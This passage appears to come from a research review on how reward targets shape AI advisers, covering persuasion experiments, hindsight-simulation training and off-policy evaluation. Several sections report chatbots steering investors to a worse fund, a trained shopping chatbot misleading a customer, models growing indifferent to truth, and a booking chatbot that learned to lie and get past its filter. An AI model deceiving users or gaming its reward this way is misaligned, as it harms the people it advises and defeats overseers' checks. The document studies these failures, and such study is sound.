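In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested whether people's opinion of an adviser reflects how much it has influenced them. They asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three drug companies' stocks, discuss the ranking with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The data came from real companies and supported several reasonable rankings. The chatbot argued for a ranking the researchers assigned without regard to the participant's own, and presented it as its own judgment.

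For half the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to their job, age, income, household and values, without changing the recommendation or the evidence. This personalization raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and moved rankings towards the chatbot's. Matching the chatbot's speaking style to the participant's personality had no clear effect.

Participants noticed that the arguments were personal and said they felt more influenced. But none of their seven ratings of the chatbot changed detectably, including its trustworthiness, its correctness and whether they would use it again. Rewarding an adviser for those ratings would therefore give it no obvious incentive to personalize its arguments or to avoid doing so, while rewarding it when people followed its recommendation would give it a strong incentive to personalize them.

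With 240 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on ratings, and a company that trains on millions of ratings can detect much smaller differences. The result therefore doesn't prove that this kind of steering has no effect on ratings, but it does show that a company can't rely on a drop in satisfaction to reveal the steering.

### Selling the worse fund

The stock rankings had no correct answer, so moving towards the chatbot's ranking didn't necessarily harm anyone. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice whose right answer was hard to see. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units per period to invest, then chose between two providers of the same index fund. One charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%.

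Someone who invests all 100 units keeps 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 of them with the first provider and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with the second, before any change in the market. Both funds follow the same index, so the second provider is better for that person whatever the market does. The first is better for anyone who invests 66 units or less.

The researchers told a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to promote either the better or the worse provider for each investor, chosen at random. When asked to find the better provider in a separate check, the model had picked it 99% of the time. Some investors learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not which choice would earn it. Others got advice from another participant, who earned a commission for selling the assigned provider.

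| Source of advice | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better provider, a baseline that few studies of advice can measure so clearly. The neutral chatbot raised that share by about 23 points or lowered it by about 29, depending on its instructions. The bank's chatbot was just as persuasive, even though people knew about the bank's bonus.

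If a bank rewarded its chatbot for selling the worse provider's fund, successful persuasion would raise the share of investors who buy it from about 36% to about 66%. If the bank instead rewarded the chatbot for the investor's final balance, the chatbot would get more reward by using the same persuasive ability to promote the better provider. Both rewards are interventional targets, but only the sales reward favors harmful advice. The experiment measures how much persuasion could increase a sales reward, but the researchers gave the chatbot its goal directly. A chatbot trained on sales would have to learn from the reward to promote the worse fund, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to lie about a booking when trained with simulated users.

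## Judging advice after its results are known

Someone who buys the worse fund on a chatbot's recommendation may be pleased with the chatbot that day but regret the purchase years later, after fees have reduced the balance. A developer could instead collect hindsight feedback, which is a rating users give after seeing the real or simulated result of acting on the advice. This is the most defensible interventional target because it rewards the adviser for what its advice led to rather than how users felt when they received it.

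Waiting for real results is slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice just to collect their ratings is hard to justify. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the results instead.

### How hindsight simulation works

1. A real or simulated user talks to the adviser.
2. The user makes a choice, such as buying one of three televisions or none.
3. A world model, here a language model that predicts what happens next, simulates the result. For example, the television turns out to lack the resolution the user needed.
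4. An evaluator who knows both the conversation and the result judges the advice.
5. Training makes the adviser more likely to give advice that evaluators judge well.

Without the third step, the evaluator has to guess how things will turn out, and the adviser has just supplied much of the material for that guess. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the state of the world and $\theta$ the user's preferences. $U(s, z; \theta)$ is the expected value, by those preferences, of what follows when a user in state of mind $z$ acts in world $s$. Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways to estimate it:

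$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z;\theta)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^{W}}\big[U(s,z;\theta)\big].$$

Foresight value is calculated from the user's beliefs, $b$, which the adviser can inflate, while hindsight value uses the world model's estimate, $P^W$. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the user, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the adviser makes the user 95% sure that an unsuitable television is suitable, buying it has a foresight value of 0.9 but a hindsight value of −1.

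The world model can even be the adviser's own underlying model, provided that it predicts the result without access to the conversation. Its predictions may be wrong, but the adviser can't directly influence them through what it tells the user. The adviser can still exploit errors in them. For example, if the world model overrates investment funds, training rewards the adviser for getting people to buy them, even by exaggerating.

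### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method in three simulated consultancies: an online shop, a restaurant guide and a service that recommends online courses. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could choose one of three options or none. The chatbot had a list of each option's price and eight features, some of them marked "not specified". The customer couldn't see the features and had to ask the chatbot about them.

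For each consultancy, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. In each comparison, a simulated customer dealt with two chatbots and said which one's service was more satisfying. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and served as the world model, and the chatbots were two much smaller Llama models.

The researchers also scored how well each customer did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, they scored 1 and 0.77.

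When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on immediate judgments in the shop, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average utility fell to −0.71. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of customers must have made one. When customers learned whether their purchase met the requirement before they judged the service, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. Using Llama-2-7B itself as the world model still gave a utility of 0.12. The pattern was the same for restaurants and courses.

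The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, giving each person a shopping task and a requirement. Participants questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item was suitable and chose whether to keep or return it. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate. All participants rated the service again.

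| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgments | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same until they found out what they had bought. This is good evidence that simulated hindsight can improve advice to real people. However, nobody spent any money, and a single fact determined whether a purchase was a mistake, whereas few decisions about careers or relationships are so easy to judge.

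The models are small and old by 2026 standards. The conference version of the paper, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), covers the same three consultancies, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a newer model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied the Llama models that Liang and colleagues had trained with ordinary RLHF and found more evidence that such training makes models indifferent to the truth. It didn't test whether judging advice after its results are known fixes the problem.

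*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) offers indirect support for training in simulation. Its model was trained with simulated patients and rewarded for meeting clinical standards, not for the patients' later outcomes. When psychiatrists played the patients, the trained model's transcript scored higher than the original model's in 76.7% of matched pairs. The trained model still made mistakes when patients hid an acute risk behind harmless complaints.

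### Results that nobody sees

Liang and colleagues also report a case in which the chatbot trained with hindsight misled a customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had adjustable racks and cost $950, option B had them too and cost $770, and option C cost less but its racks were "not specified". The chatbot told the customer that only option A was suitable. The customer bought it, overpaid by $180 and would have had no complaint afterwards, because the racks were adjustable.

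The researchers call this partial hindsight, since the customer learns only about the item they bought. They also tried oracle hindsight, which reveals all the relevant information, and it narrowed the gap between satisfaction and utility. In real life, people get only partial hindsight. If an adviser talks someone out of a good investment, for example, that person may never learn what they missed. A simulation can show what would have happened under every option, so in this respect it may be a better basis for a rating than experience.

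### A judge the adviser has already changed

In the savings example, users still rate hype highest after a year because it gave them a taste for risk that remains after they see their results. As with final reward in the dynamic-reward model, users are judging the advice by preferences it helped create.

Liang and colleagues' formulas don't cover this case because they hold $\theta$ fixed, so the conversation can change what users believe but not what they want. In the experiments, the researchers also fixed each customer's requirement before the conversation began, so a customer who needed 8K resolution at the start still needed it at the end.

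A developer could copy this arrangement by recording users' preferences before giving any advice and having a simulated evaluator judge the results by those preferences. Hype would then no longer give an adviser an advantage. But this objective is close to the value version of the counterfactual target, with the user's starting preferences as the baseline. It would also penalize an adviser whose user had changed their mind for good reasons. The shopping experiments therefore support a mixture of the two targets more than a purely interventional one.

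Beliefs can also survive bad results. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of about 50 cases of false belief among Claude users. Some had lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble after acting on their beliefs, yet most users in the group still held them and expressed no regret. A believer in a conspiracy can treat a setback as further proof of it. The researchers saw only single conversations, so some users may have changed their minds later.

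### Harm that arrives after the rating

Suppose two funds are identical except that one charges half a percentage point more per year. After one year the difference is 0.5% of the balance, which users will hardly notice among market fluctuations. After 30 years it is about 14%.

Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rating can miss if it comes too early. If the evaluator sees $N$ steps of results, the estimated difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

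$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards at one step and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The largest difference that two policies could have is $(\bar r - \underline r)/(1-\gamma)$, so the error is at most a share $\gamma^{N+1}$ of it. With monthly steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, that share is 88% after one year, 30% after ten years and 3% after thirty. These are worst cases, but they show that the guarantee is weak for advice about pensions unless the developer can wait for decades or simulate them accurately.

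Following up after a few weeks is practical. In the UK trial of personal advice from GPT-4o, Luettgau and colleagues got about 95% of participants to return after two to three weeks. People who had received advice were more likely than the control group to report following the chatbot's suggestions, but their well-being was no better. Which result is rewarded matters as much as when it is measured, because a reward for getting people to follow advice would have strongly favored the advice sessions, whereas a reward for later well-being would have given them no advantage.

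In *Position* (2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue that AI companies should offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being, using results such as less regret or progress towards the user's goals. Their example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time, but weeks of such answers can keep the person from facing the truth. If that person later reports regret, the developer still has to work out which answers contributed to it, a difficulty known as the credit-assignment problem.

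Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user see another person's perspective. The second comes from a model trained to predict how a conversation will turn out. The third compares whole conversations once their results are known. The first two provide feedback sooner, but the adviser could learn to earn good scores or predictions without helping the user, so someone would have to keep checking both signals against real results.

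Collecting those results means asking people about their finances, health or relationships long after they received the advice. Anderson and colleagues recommend asking only volunteers and collecting as little as possible. This protects privacy, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't, and people badly harmed by the advice may be among the least likely to reply.

### Advice for people who only partly follow it

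In Liang and colleagues' shop, accurate information about the products leads customers to the best purchase, so an adviser gains nothing by lying to help them. In other settings, people often know what they should do but do only part of it. An adviser can then recommend either what would be best if followed exactly or whatever produces the best behavior from people who follow advice imperfectly. In *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020) call the first goal-directed advice and the second adoption-directed advice.

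In the savers example, 80% of savers reach their deposit if they save $400 a month, and 30% do if they save $200. We also assume that 55% reach it if they save $300, and that anyone who doesn't follow the adviser saves $200.

| Message | Response | Share who reach the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| "Save $400 a month" | 40% save $400 | 50% |
| "Save $300 a month" | 90% save $300 | 52.5% |
| "If you save less than $400 a month, you have almost no chance" | 70% save $400 | 65% |

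The first message is goal-directed and the second is adoption-directed. An adviser rewarded for the number of people who reach the deposit will choose the second, although it lowers the chance of reaching the deposit from 80% to 55% for the 40% of people who would have managed to save $400. If the adviser can also use the third message, which is false, it will choose that one.

Dove and colleagues asked 817 Americans to choose between the two kinds of advice for an app, and 80.5% chose the goal-directed kind. The share ranged from about 74% for exercise and healthy living to 90% for driving to an airport, where arriving almost in time is useless. The share was similar whether people answered as developers, users or judges of which advice was more ethical. Many felt the app should give the best advice and leave it to individuals to follow it. Those who disagreed often said it was better for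 many people to make some progress than for a few to succeed completely.

The survey doesn't show that people would accept worse overall results to get goal-directed advice. In one version, the goal-directed plan worked for 90% of those who followed it, but only 15% would follow it. The other plan worked for only 15% of those who followed it, but 90% would follow it. Anyone who followed neither had a 1% chance of success. The overall success rates were therefore 14.4% for the goal-directed plan and 13.6% for the other, so participants gave up nothing by preferring the first. In the other version, both overall rates were about 27.5%.

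A separate forecast for each amount would avoid part of the dilemma. The adviser would still have to decide which plan to show first, and the order may affect how many people choose each plan.

Hindsight feedback offers little protection against the false message. Someone who saved $400 a month because of it and now owns a house has good reason to rate the adviser highly. Users who saved less and could still afford the deposit may realize that the claim was false, and if they stop trusting the adviser, its later advice will do less good. A reward that covers many years of advice would include that loss, but only when people discover the lie.

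### Honesty as a separate rule

A defender of the interventional target can reply that results should decide only between honest messages. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of messages that the developer counts as honest, the objective becomes

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{H}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(a) \mid x\,\big].$$

This rules out the false message, but the best honest result with the messages in the table is 52.5%, so 12.5% of users miss a deposit that the lie would have got them. A better honest message may recover much of that loss. If the adviser explained what each amount would achieve and offered to set up an automatic transfer, perhaps 60% of users would save $400, and 60% of all users would then reach the deposit. In the experiment cited in *Tailored to you*, few people adopted badly justified moral advice, which suggests that better reasons are one honest way to get more people to follow advice.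 But honest messages may not always do as well as false ones, and a developer who adopts the rule has to accept worse results when they don't.

A penalty for lying is weaker than a rule against it. With a penalty equivalent to 3 percentage points per lie, the false message would still beat the best honest one by 2 points. Anderson and colleagues propose training for truthfulness, helpfulness and other targets, with weights that depend on the context, and setting explicit bounds on manipulation. The bounds matter because, under the weights alone, a large enough benefit could still outweigh the penalty for a lie.

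The developer also has to decide what belongs in $\mathcal{H}$ and enforce that decision. A ban on false statements would have stopped the chatbot from calling option A the only suitable dishwasher, but not from saying "Option A has adjustable racks and costs $950", which is true and could have led to the same purchase. A ban on misleading omissions would cover that, but every explanation leaves something out, so someone must judge which omissions matter. If a model judges this, training may teach the adviser to get past it, as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot got past its filter.

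Some users might not want the rule. People set their own clocks ten minutes fast, and a saver might likewise be happy for an adviser to exaggerate the dangers of saving too little. The adviser couldn't ask permission for a particular exaggeration without spoiling its effect, so the user would have to give general permission in advance. The user then couldn't easily tell which of its other warnings to believe.

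## Learning the effects of advice from logged data

Once a developer has chosen a result to reward, they need to know how each kind of advice affects it. They could run a new experiment, but that takes time and may expose people to bad advice. Most companies already have logs of past sessions. Off-policy evaluation uses one policy's logs to estimate how well a different policy would do.

### When logs are sufficient

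Let $\mu(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the old adviser gave advice $a$ to a user about whom it knew $x$. The logs are enough to work out the interventional target if three conditions hold:

1. The logs include everything the adviser knew when it chose its advice.
2. Nothing missing from the logs affected both the advice and the result. A missing factor of this kind is a confounder.
3. The adviser sometimes gave each kind of advice under evaluation to each kind of user, so $\mu(a \mid x)$ is never zero. This condition is called overlap.

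For an automated adviser, the first condition nearly guarantees the second, because only its inputs and chance determine its advice. The main exception is when users choose which adviser to consult. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds a consistency condition: the recorded result must be the one the recorded advice produces. A log that labels both a mild sales pitch and an outrageous one as "hype" would violate this condition.

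Suppose a developer wants to evaluate a new policy $\pi$. The trick is to multiply each logged result $Y$ by how much more often the new policy would give that advice than the old one did:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\tfrac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\mu(A \mid x)}\,Y \,\Big|\, x\Big] = \sum_a \mu(a \mid x)\,\tfrac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a, x] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y(a) \mid x].$$

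The two $\mu$ terms cancel, which requires overlap. The last step replaces the average result among users who happened to hear $a$ with the average if everyone heard it, which requires that there be no confounder. The right-hand side is the average result under the new policy. With $n$ logged sessions, the estimate is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\,y_i.$$

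This is inverse-propensity weighting, since the propensity is the probability $\mu$.

Suppose the savings adviser has logged 1,000 sessions, in which it randomly gave 800 users the explanation and 200 the hype. To estimate the effect of giving everyone the hype, the developer counts each hype session 1/0.2 = 5 times. The 200 one-year ratings from those sessions average 4.3 and total 860, so the weighted estimate is 5 × 860 / 1,000 = 4.3. Each explanation session counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, which gives an estimate of 3.9. A plain average of each group gives the same results here because every user had the same chance of hearing the hype. The weights matter when that chance varied between users.

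### When hype goes to the bold

Now suppose half the users were risk-tolerant and half were cautious, and the adviser could tell them apart by the tone of their messages. It gave most of the hype to the risk-tolerant half.

| | Risk-tolerant (500) | Cautious (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Heard hype | 180 | 20 |
| Heard the explanation | 320 | 480 |
| Average rating after hype | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Average rating after the explanation | 4.1 | 3.7 |

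Hype would still average 4.3 if everyone heard it, and the explanation would average 3.9, a gap of 0.4 points. But in the logs, the 200 hype sessions average 4.70 and the 800 explanation sessions average 3.86, so the gap appears to be 0.84 points.

If the company kept the messages, it can correct this by counting each hype session with a risk-tolerant user 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8 times and each one with a cautious user 1/0.04 = 25 times, which returns the estimate to 4.3. If it deleted the messages to protect privacy, it can only count every hype session five times, and it gets 4.7. Collecting a million sessions would make that wrong estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it, because the effect is not identified, meaning that no amount of this kind of data could yield the right answer. Bareinboim and colleagues give a graphical test for when logs are sufficient despite an unrecorded cause, but using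 it requires a causal graph that the developer can trust.

The correction also makes the estimate less stable. Twenty cautious users represent 500, so if one of them gives a rating of 1 instead of 5, the estimate for the whole population falls by 0.1, which is a quarter of the real gap.

### Advice that never occurred

The logs can't show how well silence would work, because the adviser always said something, but the formula may still produce a number. Suppose a policy stays silent half the time and explains half the time, and its true average rating is 3.45. The formula gives 1.95, because it adds nothing for the silent half. A common variant divides by the total of the weights instead of the number of sessions and gives 3.9, which would be correct only if silence were as good as the explanation. The developer can't tell from either number that the logs contain no data on half of the policy.

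A system that always makes the same choice in the same situation has this problem everywhere. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing methods relying on randomness in the logs are severely biased in this case.

Companies can create overlap deliberately. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes how Netflix evaluates new ways of choosing artwork and video previews. Netflix sets aside some traffic for exploration and records the exact probability of each choice at the time. It avoids ordinary production logs for this because the production system shows some images far more often than others, so a new model that chooses different images looks worse than it is.

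Spreading choices evenly over every option isn't always best. In an example from *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), estimates from 1,000 uniformly random choices were often extremely low or high. If only a few of many options are worth considering, most random choices provide no information about them.

### Replies that occur only once

A chatbot writes a reply word by word, so the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words. A logged reply's weight is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the new model gives each word 95% of the probability that the old model gave it. After 200 words, the weight is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.000035. Nearly all the logged replies then get weights close to zero, while a rare one may get an enormous weight. Many companies also use models that don't provide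 these probabilities.

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, compare replies by meaning instead. Their method works like this:

1. AI judges score the new model's replies.
2. People's ratings of the old model's replies reveal how far the judges tend to be off.
3. Each of those errors gets more weight if the old reply is close in meaning to replies the new model gives.
4. The weighted average error corrects the judges' average score.

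A doubly robust estimate starts with predicted ratings and uses weighted sessions only to correct them. It approaches the right answer if either the predictions or the weights are right, but a confounder can make both wrong.

Xiang and colleagues used data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, to estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4's answer to a rival's. When several small models voted on each answer, the estimate was off by 2.9 percentage points on average. The error was 13.0 points for a doubly robust method with estimated weights and 15.3 points when the much larger model DeepSeek-V3.1 judged alone.

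The method needs old replies that cover the same range of meanings as the new ones, and it assumes that judges make similar errors on similar replies. The second assumption is doubtful for advice. An accurate explanation of a fund and hype about the same fund may be close in meaning, yet a judge may overrate only the hype. The paper covers only single exchanges and leaves conversations for later work.

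A simpler approach is to sort replies into a few kinds. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied 280 rated replies from a health coach that seven students used. They evaluated only whether the coach used a tool, such as web search, and whether it answered concisely or in detail. They had to estimate how likely the coach was to make each choice, and they capped the weights at 50 so that no session could dominate.

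Always using a tool got the best overall score, 0.304 compared with 0.044 for never using one. But it lowered task results and satisfaction among users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. With seven users in four groups, at least one group had a single member, so the study provides little evidence about which users tools harm.

### When users choose the model

Users often pick their own chatbot, and the reason for their choice may also affect their ratings. Someone who likes short answers may choose a terse model and then rate it highly. That model's average rating in the logs would then be higher than if all users had rated it.

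Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine three sources to deal with this. The first is a large log of users' own choices. The second is a small experiment that assigns models at random, and the third is a simulator that reruns each model on stored prompts. If $M$ is a reply and $r^*(x, M)$ is its average rating in the experiment, the value of model $a$ in situation $x$ is

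$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \text{sim}(x,a)}\big[r^*(x,M)\big].$$

The formula uses the simulator's replies and the experiment's unbiased ratings of them, but not the log. The log can make the estimate more precise, but it can't replace the experiment.

The result depends on these conditions:

- Chance alone assigns the models in the experiment.
- The simulator produces the replies that real users would get, and only kinds of reply that the experiment covers.
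- People judge a given reply in the same way in the log, in the experiment and after release.
- A user's hidden traits don't affect the reply except through the recorded input.
- The situations in the experiment are typical of those the developer cares about.

The paper tests several ways of using the log on stored summaries that 20 models wrote of 48 news articles. Its artificial logs and experiments are both drawn from this collection. It measures how far the recommended model fell short of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 2,000 log entries and only 20 randomized ratings, the experiment alone gave a shortfall of 0.0170, compared with 0.0128 for the best method that used the log. With 200 randomized ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 compared with 0.0128.

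Some of the log's apparent benefit may be chance. With 20 randomized ratings, the shortfall fell from 0.0170 to 0.0140 when the log grew to 20,000 entries, even for the method that uses only the experiment and not the log.

A second test, on software repairs, showed how a method can learn the wrong features from a log. One method used the log to learn a compact description of each repair, including its size and how focused it was. This worked well when the reward depended on such features, but when the reward depended mainly on whether the repair worked, it did much worse than methods that used the logged ratings directly. A savings company could likewise use its logs to learn a description of advice whose features predict a thumbs up but not a sound pension.

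Jin and Syrgkanis limit their result to single exchanges. In a conversation, a cautious user asks different follow-up questions from a bold one, so the user's hidden traits affect what the model says next. Rerunning the model on a stored conversation wouldn't reproduce the questions the user would have asked after a different reply.

### Small experiments inside ordinary use

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same user could have received a different reply to the same message. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) treats each such session as an experiment on one person. This requires the company to log a reply the user could have seen but didn't, along with its probability relative to that of the reply the user saw.

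This could rescue the savings company that deleted its users' messages. Suppose the chatbot drafts two replies for each user and tosses a coin to decide which to show. The company labels both drafts as hype or explanation and ignores the sessions where they are of the same kind. It then calculates

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{hype shown, explanation not}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{explanation shown, hype not}].$$

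Only the coin determines which of these two groups a user is in, so the groups are comparable even if unrecorded traits determined which drafts the chatbot wrote.

If each draft is hype with a probability of 36% for risk-tolerant users and 4% for cautious ones, about 230 risk-tolerant and 38 cautious users will have one draft of each kind. The calculation gives an effect of 0.61 points. Unlike the 0.84 from the raw logs, this is a causal effect, but it applies only to users with one draft of each kind. It is larger than the 0.4 for all users because 86% of this group is risk-tolerant.

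If the company kept the conversations but logged no second reply, it can rerun the model later. Athey and colleagues suggest repeating this until the kind of reply the user saw has come up a set number of times. If the user saw hype and it takes 20 attempts to get five replies with hype, the weight is 20/5 = 4. This method gives the correct weight on average. It requires the original model, prompt and settings, so it may be impossible if the company has retired the model. The developer should leave out users who nearly always get the same kind of reply, because without overlap the weights become huge.

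The estimate includes the effects of everything that tends to come with the feature. If the chatbot's hype is also shorter and friendlier than its explanations, the 0.61 partly reflects brevity and friendliness. The estimate is useful to a company deciding whether to let its chatbot hype more often, but it doesn't measure the effect of adding exaggeration alone.

In a theoretical example, Athey and colleagues consider a site that picks loan appeals to suit each reader. The more strongly the site matched appeals to an unrecorded trait, the further an ordinary regression's estimate was from the true effect, even after adjusting for every recorded variable. The comparison within pairs stayed correct. They also propose checking ordinary analyses by testing whether the features of replies that nobody saw seem to affect ratings. Unseen replies can't affect ratings, so if they seem to, the analysis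 is picking up differences between users.

### Users who don't report back

All these methods need a result, and most users never give a rating or say what happened later. The missing results do little harm if the users who answer are typical, but they inflate the average rating if satisfied users answer more often than disappointed ones. Suppose that 60% of the people who hear hype are satisfied a year later and would rate it 4.9, while the other 40% are disappointed and would rate it 3.4. The true average is 4.3. If every satisfied user answers the survey but only a quarter of the disappointed ones do, the average of the answers is 4.7.

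Weighting users by how likely they are to answer doesn't solve this when the likelihood depends on the missing rating itself. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, consider patients who skip a questionnaire because their symptoms have worsened. They use what is recorded next, which for the savings adviser might be whether the user takes money out of the fund the following month. The developer uses data from users who answered to learn how withdrawals relate to ratings, then uses withdrawals to fill in the missing ratings. The method did well against existing ones in simulations and on hospital sepsis data.

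For this to work, later behavior has to carry enough information to distinguish the possible ratings. Among users in the same situation who would give the same rating, later behavior also has to be unrelated to whether they answered the survey. That condition would fail if the survey itself prompted people to withdraw their money. Finally, for each possible rating, some of the people who would give it must answer. If those who lost the most never answer, or delete the app and leave no later records, the method can't recover their results.

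### A year of advice

Suppose the savings adviser talks to each user once a month and hypes the fund with 20% probability each time. To learn what a year of hype does, the developer needs users who heard it 12 times in a row. Only about one user in 244 million ($5^{12}$) would have, and that person's rating would get a weight of 244 million.

Even small differences between policies accumulate over many decisions, as *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) points out. In *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nie, Badrinath and colleagues, 2026), players attempted an average of 490 puzzles a year. If a new policy chose the same puzzle as the old one 99% of the time, it would match the old one on all 490 puzzles for fewer than 1% of players.

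That study used unusually good logs, covering 1.5 billion attempts by 3.1 million people on Chess.com. The site picks puzzles at random from a range around the player's rating and makes them easier after mistakes. Nie and colleagues trained a new policy on these logs and estimated that it served beginners better than the site's rule, particularly those whose ratings had stagnated. But they used one-step weights, which correct only for the choice of the current puzzle. The players' histories still came from the site's rule, so the estimate doesn't show how a player would develop over a year with the new policy.

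Better methods exist when the logs record every condition through which earlier choices affect later results. Without such a record, the variance of general-purpose estimates typically grows exponentially with the number of steps, according to *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026). A chess player's puzzle rating may capture much of the effect of practice, but a savings app has no comparable record of how its advice has changed a user's trust, beliefs and taste for risk.

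Lasting changes in users also affect which users remain in the logs. In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) warn that students who keep using a tutoring system may be more motivated or more able than those who stop. They adjust for estimated ability, but not for motivation. If hype drives cautious users away from the savings app and makes the others keener on risk, the sessions logged after a year will come mostly from people whom hype already suited or whose preferences it changed.

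The company can avoid these weights by randomizing once per user instead of once per message. If it assigns a fifth of its users to hype for the whole year, each of them gets a weight of 5 instead of 244 million. But it then has to run the experiment for a year, follow up with the users who leave, and justify giving anyone a year of hype.

### Which results logs can teach

If an app sometimes varied its messages at random, its ordinary logs are a good source for studying results that follow quickly and that the app records for everyone, such as whether a user clicks a link or buys a fund. Immediate ratings are nearly as easy to study if most people give them. Measuring regret or well-being a year later requires a follow-up survey, and measuring the effects of a whole year of advice requires a year-long experiment. No log records how much a user would have valued a result with the preferences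 they would have had without the advice.

A developer who rewards whatever the logs measure best will therefore tend to reward immediate reactions, which favor hype. A few thousand one-year follow-ups with randomly chosen users would be more useful for training an adviser on lasting results than millions of extra thumbs-up ratings.

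## Learning the unaided choice from logged data

The savings adviser's logs contain no silent sessions. To learn what share of users would buy the fund unaided, the developer has to switch the adviser off for some of them at random, much like the counterfactual oracle's erasures. With enough silent sessions, the developer can estimate this share for each kind of user the app can recognize. The choice version of the counterfactual target needs only these estimates.

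Withholding advice reveals a user's unaided choice only if the user acts as they would have if the adviser had never existed. A user who asks a question and gets an error message may instead put off the decision.

Withheld advice can also reveal the average unaided choice of people who sought advice for reasons that the app doesn't record. Suppose 60% of users open the adviser and 40% ignore it, and 25% of those who ignore it buy the fund. When the developer switches the adviser off for a random sample of all users, 40% of the sample buy. If $q$ is the unaided share among users who would open the adviser, then

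$$0.4 \times 25\% + 0.6 \times q = 40\%,$$

so $q$ is 50%. Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, point out that this algebra works for any treatment with two values, whatever the hidden causes. It generally fails with three. If some users hear the explanation and others hear hype, for unrecorded reasons, the equation has two unknown shares and the silent group reveals only their weighted average.

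### How many users did the advice move?

An average doesn't show how many individual decisions the advice changed. 40% of users buy the fund when the adviser says nothing and 70% buy it after the explanation, so between 10% and 40% would buy it either way. If that share is $b$, the explanation moves $70\% - b$ of users from the fixed-rate account to the fund and $40\% - b$ from the fund to the account.

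So the explanation moved between 30% and 60% of users to the fund. After hype, 90% buy. That 90% and the 40% who buy unaided add up to 130%, so at least 30% of users would buy either way, and hype moved between 50% and 60% of users to the fund.

| | Accurate explanation | Hype |
|---|---|---|
| Would buy the fund with or without the advice | 10% to 40% | 30% to 40% |
| Moved from the account to the fund | 30% to 60% | 50% to 60% |
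| Moved from the fund to the account | 0% to 30% | 0% to 10% |

If a share $p$ of people choose an option unaided and a share $q$ choose it after advice, the share whom the advice moved to that option is between $\max(0,\, q-p)$ and $\min(q,\, 1-p)$.

Hype raises purchases more than the explanation does, but the ranges overlap, so these figures don't prove that hype moved more people to the fund. The explanation may have changed the decisions of anywhere from 30% to 90% of users.

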